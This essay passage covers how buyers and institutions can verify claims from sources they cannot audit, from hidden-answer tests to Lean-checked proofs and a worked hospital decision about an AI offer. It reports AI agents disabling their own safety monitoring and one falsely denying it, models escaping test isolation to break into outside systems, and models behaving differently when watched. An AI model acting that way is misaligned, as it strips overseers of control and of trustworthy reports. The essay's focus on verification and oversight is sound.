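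A seller can run out of money just when buyers need refunds. A company with $10 million that has sold a thousand of these machines can refund a hundred buyers, but if the design is bad, all thousand will want their money back. A bond from an insurer or a bank is therefore safer than the seller's own promise. Neither covers defects that appear after it expires.

### Tests in which the buyer hides the answer

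A buyer who worries that a device does nothing can test it by asking the seller to find an answer that the buyer has hidden. An official testing the bomb detectors sold to Iraq could have rolled dice to choose one of four identical boxes, put explosives in it, and asked the seller to find them, repeating this ten times. The table compares a detector that only guesses with a real one that is right 90% of the time.

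| Correct answers needed out of ten | Chance that the guessing device passes | Chance that the real device passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.35% | 98.7% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 73.6% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 34.9% |

If the pass mark is seven correct answers out of ten, a pass multiplies the odds that the device is real by about 280. An official who gave it a 1% chance before the test should give it a 74% chance after one pass, and about 99.9% after a second pass in another ten rounds. If he required all ten answers to be correct, he would reject a real device about two times in three.

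These figures hold only if nobody leaks the answer. Elf's managers spoiled their test by giving the inventors the maps the device was supposed to produce. Even an honest official can give the answer away by glancing at the right box, so the person watching the test shouldn't know the answer either.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A seller who can try three times has about a 1% chance of passing by luck. If the Army had tested 41 useless detectors once each, there would have been a 13% chance that at least one passed. The official therefore has to count every attempt, including any that the seller blames on damp weather or a tired operator. The seller has fewer excuses for failing if he agrees beforehand that the conditions are fair.

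### Prizes and replication

A prize lets a buyer pay for a result without choosing a supplier. Anyone can try, and the buyer pays only the winner. This works well when the buyer doesn't know who might succeed, but it attracts only people willing to perform in public on the buyer's terms.

A prize can confirm that the winner has a capability, but it can't show that people who didn't compete lack it. On 13 January 1908 Henri Farman won a French prize for flying a one-kilometre circuit. The Wrights had made comparable flights more than three years earlier. One of them told Chanute that they would have liked the prize for sentimental reasons but had decided not to pursue it. Someone who judged by the prize alone would have thought Farman was ahead.

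Independent replication is stronger evidence, because a second team gets the result without relying on the first team's honesty or equipment. But the second team usually has to know the method, which brings back Arrow's problem. A confidentiality agreement may solve it if the seller trusts the team. A failed replication can also be hard to interpret, because the second team may be less skilled.

When the method stays secret, outsiders can still question witnesses. In 1906 *Scientific American*, which had doubted the Wright brothers, sent questionnaires to 17 people who had reportedly seen them fly. Eleven replied, and their answers convinced the editor. The brothers had supplied the names, so a determined fraudster might have arranged the same thing, but he would have needed many reliable accomplices.

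### Answers that are easier to check than to find

A buyer can check some answers without relying on anyone else's word. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying each prime in turn, starting with 2, takes 24 divisions, but checking the answer, 89 and 97, takes only one multiplication.

The gap between searching and checking grows quickly with the size of the number. If the two primes had ten digits each, the same search could take hundreds of millions of divisions, while the multiplication would take a few minutes on paper. There are faster ways to search, but checking is still much easier.

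The buyer doesn't need to trust whoever supplies such an answer. He can check that the numbers multiply to 8,633 even if they come from a known swindler. Such checks also give a seller a way around Arrow's problem, which is that he would have nothing left to sell if he told the buyer the factors of the number the buyer cares about. The buyer can instead multiply two large primes of his own and hand over only the product. A seller who returns the primes shows that he can factor numbers of that size, and reveals neither his method nor the answer he wants to sell.

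Many promises can't be checked this way. A drug company can't hand over a short piece of evidence that a new drug will do no harm over twenty years, so the buyer may have to wait that long to find out.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is also supposed to be easier to check than to find, but a long one can take experts months or years to read. Lean, a programming language for proofs, checks them with a small program called a kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In 2026, Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, but nobody has to read every line to know that the theorem follows.

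Lean can also expose gaps in an argument that looks complete. AI agents produced the first full argument for *Stafford's conjecture on cyclicity of torsion modules* (2026), and it read like an ordinary paper. When agents translated it into Lean, they had to change the parts they couldn't check as written.

A reader still has to trust a few things. The kernel could have a bug, so some mathematicians also run a second one written by other people. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) reports doing this for theorems whose formal proofs Claude had written. A talk by Lean (2026) points out that a disagreement between two kernels can expose bugs that neither would catch alone. A proof may also take some results as given. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) assumes two published results and runs its largest computations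 outside the kernel, so readers have to trust those too.

The most important part of a Lean proof to read is the statement of the theorem, because Lean can confirm that the proof is valid but not that the theorem is the one the reader had in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers with proofs of hundreds of open problems, and Lean proofs for about 42% of the papers. Johan Commelin, who directs a project that maintains Lean's mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that some of the Lean versions appeared to prove less than the papers did, and that human experts have to read the Lean code to find out whether they do.

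Checking the statement is manageable if it is short and separate from the proof. AxiomProver, an AI system from Axiom Math, puts the two in different files, as its developers explain in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026). For *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), Mghirbi had AI agents write the Lean proof but forbade them to change the statement file, add axioms or leave gaps. An expert can then read the short statement file carefully and let the kernel check the proof.

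### The Cohen–Lenstra result

Google DeepMind posted a good example on 2 December 2026. An ordinary whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 is allowed, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians use an object called the class group to measure how badly unique factorisation fails.

In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. Some of these groups come from imaginary quadratic fields, which are number systems built from the square root of a negative number. Cohen and Lenstra predicted that the class group of such a field has, on average, exactly 2 elements that give the neutral element when five copies are combined, counting the neutral element itself.

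DeepMind proved this with Cogentic, a team of AI agents that used an internal version of Gemini 4 and was guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The main theorems passed Lean's check. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), the main paper is 191 pages long, and Pagano identified the central idea only after Cogentic had a complete proof. He then turned that idea into a more general method, which the agents used to prove further results.

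Lean checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement, regardless of how well Pagano understood the argument or what went on inside the model that found it. Before Cogentic reached the exact value, it had proved only that the average stays below some fixed limit. A Lean proof of that weaker result would also have passed, so a reader has to confirm that the code puts the average at exactly 2 and defines class groups correctly. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) explains that DeepMind posted the papers first and promised the Lean code soon afterwards. Outsiders need that code to read the formal statement and run the check themselves.

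### What happens outside the test

These methods all test what the source produces, and a buyer can be satisfied with the results and still come to harm. The Wrights' machine had made nine flights at Fort Myer before the crash that killed Selfridge. Nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety, since a machine that crashed on 28% of its flights would complete nine without a crash about 5% of the time. The rebuilt machine passed every trial in 1909, but the Army retired it by March 1911 after several crashes and repairs, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wright 1909 Military Flyer*. The specification had required an hour-long flight but did not require two years of safe service.

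A buyer can hold back part of the payment for a few years, which gives slow problems time to appear. This helps only if someone looks for them. The Army timed the aeroplane's speed with stopwatches, but a side effect that nobody thinks to measure won't affect the payment.

Tests are least informative about a source that behaves differently when it knows the buyer is watching. Surprise tests are better, but they easily miss rare misconduct. A source that cheats once in a thousand cases will pass a hundred random tests about 90% of the time, and one that can recognise the tests will pass any number of them.

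Even a perfect check of an answer can miss harm done while producing it. An AI system could copy private files from the computer it was using while working on a correct proof. The proof would still pass, because Lean's kernel checks only the proof.

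## How should an institution weigh an offer from an AI system it cannot fully audit?

Nobody can yet fully audit a leading AI system, which would mean finding out how it works and what it will do in untested situations. An institution can still test what the system produces, as the Army tested the Wrights' aeroplane. But unlike an aeroplane, an AI system may be able to recognise that it is being tested and argue for its own purchase.

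### Claims, proposals and results

Most offers come from the model's developer, which might claim that the model will find flaws in a bank's software without leaking the bank's data. The bank can sue the developer for lying about this, but the developer is also trying to make a sale. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how both companies were trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. Even a warning can help a company convince investors. OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first. That may well be true, but the announcement is also a way to let customers know that the model is powerful.

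An AI system could also make a proposal of its own. For example, a system that analyses test results for a hospital group might offer to work out better drug doses if it could read every patient's records and change prescriptions directly. The hospital group would grant the access now and get the benefit later, and the developer might not know about the offer. Agents already make small proposals like this when they ask for permission to open more files to finish a task.

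A finished result requires less trust because the hospital doesn't have to predict how the system will behave next year. If the system hands over a table of doses, pharmacists can compare it with published trials and ignore the system's reasons for producing it. A computer can do most of the checking for a mathematical proof. Software is harder to check because a patch can fix one flaw and introduce another.

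It therefore makes sense, where possible, to ask the system for results before accepting its proposal. The hospital could ask it to calculate doses of a single drug from old records, with the names removed, before granting it any further access. This won't work for every benefit, because a system that monitors patients for sudden changes is useful only while it has access to their data.

### What outside auditors can find out

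Some of the most detailed audits come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. METR (2026) found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

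A badly supported conclusion can still be true, and outsiders often can't tell whether it is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, such as its internal tests. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but most readers had not.

Anthropic gave METR much more access for its next report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This finding is useful, but it covers only one kind of risk from one month's models. A hospital that installs a later model for a different purpose can't assume it still applies.

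An evaluator that has access to evidence may still be unable to publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

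Even the auditors were unsure what much of this evidence meant. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports their estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Even with unusually good access to one company, they couldn't measure this speed to within a factor of two.

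Tests of ability have a related problem. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR estimates what a model can do by giving it some tasks it can solve and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could no longer put a reliable upper limit on its ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. The hospital can find out whether a system can calculate doses without knowing the upper limit of its ability, but it needs that limit to rule out that the same system could break into the payroll.

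### Assessors inside the company

OpenAI has begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, settling disputes and when the assessors may publish. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit, but customers may be using the system for a while before they hear about the problem.

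Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors access like an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

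These limits matter because at Elf and Walgreens, someone inside or hired by the company had doubts but no way to act on them. An employee with doubts about a model may not want to go through the company to tell an assessor.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Auditors can also look for signs of a model's motives in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review this reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not doing badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that the review also caught many cases of cheating. METR was more confident in its results because OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions about the model, so part of the audit relied on the developer's word.

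The written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. Interpretability researchers try to get around this by studying a model's internal activity to work out what it is computing. If they found that a system was tracking whether anyone was watching it, and that this changed its answers, the hospital would have a strong reason to refuse access. A clean result is less informative. In an invented example, a method detects 60% of models with a harmful hidden aim and raises a false alarm for 5% of the rest. If the hospital initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the system has such an aim, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 10%.

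The 60% figure would be hard to establish. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim and test whether their method finds it, but an aim they planted may be easier to find than one that nobody intended.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear regulators already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write similar documents before continuing to train their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power.

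The proposal includes some good protections against wishful thinking. Under the guidelines, which 卜 summarises in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member writes a dissent identifying flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Each senior leader who reviews the case can then stop the training. Elf's geologists had neither a right to an answer nor a veto. But the leaders work for the company that wants to train the model, so their approval is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

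OpenAI also wants its staff to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. So the company regards this as a practical problem, and a buyer should too. A safety case for training concerns the developer's own computers, so a hospital would need a separate argument about what will happen when the finished model starts changing prescriptions.

### A discovery that outsiders checked in secret

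Sometimes publishing the evidence would be dangerous. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, but they did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

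Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk, and it let other cryptographers examine the work.

Readers of the December statement can't do this, and both companies benefit if people think their models are powerful. But Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had already confirmed to journalists on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and that it concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not say which algorithms or who had found the weaknesses.

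This is much better evidence than the companies' word alone, because the agency has specialists and doesn't sell AI models. But it may not be fully independent, because the agency learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and it is unclear from Whitehouse's remarks whether British experts had tested the mathematics themselves. If they had relied on their American colleagues, the two governments' statements would amount to one check.

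A source can sometimes prove a claim without revealing its method. Someone who says they can recover secret keys can prove it by recovering one that a sceptic has made, just as a seller who claims to have a factoring method can factor a number the buyer has chosen. But many weaknesses make an attack only slightly easier and still impossible to carry out, so they can't be demonstrated this way. The sceptic then needs a trusted expert who has seen the argument.

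The companies' behaviour also suggests that they take the discovery seriously. They had planned to move their systems over several years to newer standards, which do not share the weaknesses, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Hurrying costs money, and they would have little reason to spend it if they thought the discovery was worthless. This evidence is imperfect, since they would have had to make the move eventually.

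Other organisations face a fairly easy decision, because governments were already telling them to adopt the new standards as protection against future quantum computers. A company that hurries the switch therefore risks only the extra cost. If that is 2 million dollars, and a break-in through the old cryptography would cost 50 million, hurrying pays if it has more than a 4% chance of preventing such a break-in. Even if the discovery is valid, the risk to an ordinary company may be lower than that. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and his agency kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

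### An agent's account of its own work

An institution that asks an AI system what it has done may get a false answer. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened safety monitoring during ordinary programming work. In both cases, the agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

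OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. It did not consider these incidents among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The false denial may not have been a deliberate lie, but that makes little difference to the user, because the monitoring was gone and the agent's report was wrong either way.

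One case shows that an agent's denial is not proof, even in a company that knows its own models well, though it can't show how often agents give false reports. In an invented example, an agent removes a safeguard in 1% of its tasks and denies it in half of those. It always says so when it has left the safeguard alone. Its denial therefore lowers the chance that the safeguard is gone from 1% to about 0.5%. Comparing the program before and after the agent's work would settle the question and usually takes little time.

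A hospital that gives an AI system access to patient records for one purpose should expect that the system may interpret the permission more broadly than the hospital meant. The hospital needs a log of what the system opened, stored where the system can't change it.

### A worked decision

The hospital can now put numbers on the proposal to improve drug doses, though all the numbers here are invented. Before any test, the managers think there is a 20% chance that the offer is genuine. Full adoption would gain $100 million if it is genuine, but wrong doses and leaked records would cost $300 million if it is false. Unlike the stranger's $1,000 fee, this loss occurs only if the offer is false.

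The hospital tests the system on old cases with the outcomes hidden. A genuine offer passes 90% of the time and a false one 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 9. A pass therefore raises the odds that the offer is genuine from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%.

However, the false offer might be more likely to pass than this. The system may have helped choose the cases or seen the outcomes during its training, or it may be able to tell old cases from live patients and take care only with the old ones. If a false offer passes 80% of the time for such reasons, the likelihood ratio is only 1.125, and a pass raises the probability that the offer is true from 20% to about 22%.

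The managers also consider a limited trial, in which the system only suggests doses and doctors approve each one. The trial would gain 40 if the offer is genuine and lose 30 if it is false.

| Chance that the offer is genuine | Average value of full adoption | Average value of the limited trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (before the test) | −220 | −16 |
| 69% (after passing a sound test) | −23 | +18 |
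| 22% (after passing a weak test) | −212 | −15 |

Full adoption is justified only if the probability is above 75%, so the hospital should refuse it even after a sound test. The trial is justified above about 43%, because it offers two fifths of the gain but risks only a tenth of the loss. After a weak test, the hospital should refuse both.

The managers may not know which kind of test they have run. With the same prior, the trial is worthwhile only if false offers pass less than 30% of the time. If there is more than about a 29% chance that the test is the weak kind, the average pass rate for false offers exceeds this limit and the trial loses money. It is therefore often better to spend money finding out whether the system could have influenced the test than repeating the same test.

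### Divide the offer and set the stake first

An institution can judge the parts of an offer separately, because some are easier to check than others. Suppose an AI system offers a hospital better drug doses but asks for patients' names and addresses and control over prescriptions. The hospital can check whether the doses are better and whether the system needs names and addresses to calculate them. It can't easily check what the system would do with control over prescriptions, so it can accept the doses and refuse the control. There is direct evidence from mathematics that this approach works, since computers now check proofs by AI systems that nobody has audited. Applying it to medicine is an extrapolation, because patients' reactions are much harder to check than a proof.

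Before they hear the system's case, the managers should also write down the most they are willing to lose and what the system has to achieve. AI systems can be more persuasive than professional persuaders, and whoever makes the offer can always describe a larger benefit. If the managers later want to raise the limit, they should need new evidence from a source independent of the system and its seller, so a salesman's report that a rival hospital is about to sign would not count.

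The evidence for setting a written limit comes mostly from studies of people. Fraud victims often paid much more in the end than they would have agreed to at the start, and in one experiment, paying people for accuracy helped only if they knew about the payment while they were listening. Experiments on AI persuasion have measured opinions, quiz answers and small donations. Nobody seems to have tested whether a written limit protects an institution from a persuasive AI system.

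### Use testers who gain nothing from a pass

The people who run the test should earn the same whether the system passes or fails, and neither the developer nor the system should choose the test cases. In the example, if better testing cut the share of false offers that pass from 10% to 5%, a pass would raise the probability that the offer is true to about 82%, and full adoption would gain 27 on average instead of losing 23.

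METR's reviews are direct evidence that outsiders notice weaknesses in a developer's argument. The idea that testers with a stake in success let more false offers through comes from human cases, such as the sponsors of Elf's aircraft. It probably applies to AI too, since people still run the tests, but a direct comparison would be more convincing.

Testers shouldn't gain when a system fails either, or they will reject too many good systems. If half of all genuine offers failed the test, a pass would also be less informative.

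### Limit the losses that nobody can undo

The trial is worth running only if its losses stay near 30. The hospital can cancel the system's access in a minute, but it can't get back records that the system has copied elsewhere. The hospital should therefore start with data that would do little harm if leaked and drugs that would do little harm at the wrong dose.

Technical limits on an AI system can fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test of cyberattack skills in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so an ordinary product would probably be less likely to do this.

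Suppose a false offer has some chance of breaking out of the trial and causing the full loss of 300. If the offer is 69% likely to be genuine, the trial is still worthwhile as long as that chance is below about 22%. If a breakout would cause a loss of 3,000, the limit falls to 2%. The worst possible loss therefore matters more than the ordinary one, and it is also the hardest to estimate.

A successful trial is not enough reason to remove the limits. A false source could behave well during the trial to win more access, just as the fraudsters paid Maria's first withdrawal. If 80% of false offers and 90% of genuine ones look good in the trial, success raises the probability that the offer is genuine from 69% to only about 72%, still below the 75% needed for full adoption. The comparison comes from human fraud, and the October incidents don't show that an AI system would wait for a bigger opportunity.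 The hospital can expand in small steps without assuming that it would.

### Put a price on delay

Every check takes time, and a hospital that refuses a genuine offer may lose patients it could have saved, so some people would object to this much caution. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. An institution that insisted on a full audit would have to refuse every leading AI system, including those that would help it most.

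The objection is especially strong where the danger is growing. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks by AI. Hospitals and water plants were among the likely targets. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. A hospital that spends a year examining a defensive tool could suffer an attack in the meantime.

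Some of the companies behind this warning sell such tools, and a deadline from a seller deserves some suspicion. But the warning may still be right, so the hospital should estimate the harm that waiting could cause and weigh it in its decision.

Suppose the hospital could run a second test as good as the first, with unrelated errors. Testing again and adopting fully after another pass would be worth about 53 on average, compared with 18 for starting the limited trial now. If each month of waiting takes away a tenth of the benefit, the second test is better as long as it takes less than about five and a half months. The hospital could also run the limited trial while it waits.

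Larger benefits can change the decision. If a genuine offer would gain 160 instead of 100, and the trial's results stayed the same, full adoption at 69% would be worth as much as the trial. The managers should get their estimate of the gain from someone other than the source.

The same calculation applies to lives. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a month, and an AI-designed treatment, again with a 69% chance of being genuine, would save half of them. Delaying the treatment two months to check it would lose about 690 lives on average. Even a perfect check would save lives overall only if a false treatment would kill more than about 2,250 people before doctors withdrew it. If a false treatment would have no effect, and patients had no other treatment to give up, doctors should start at once and check the treatment while using it.
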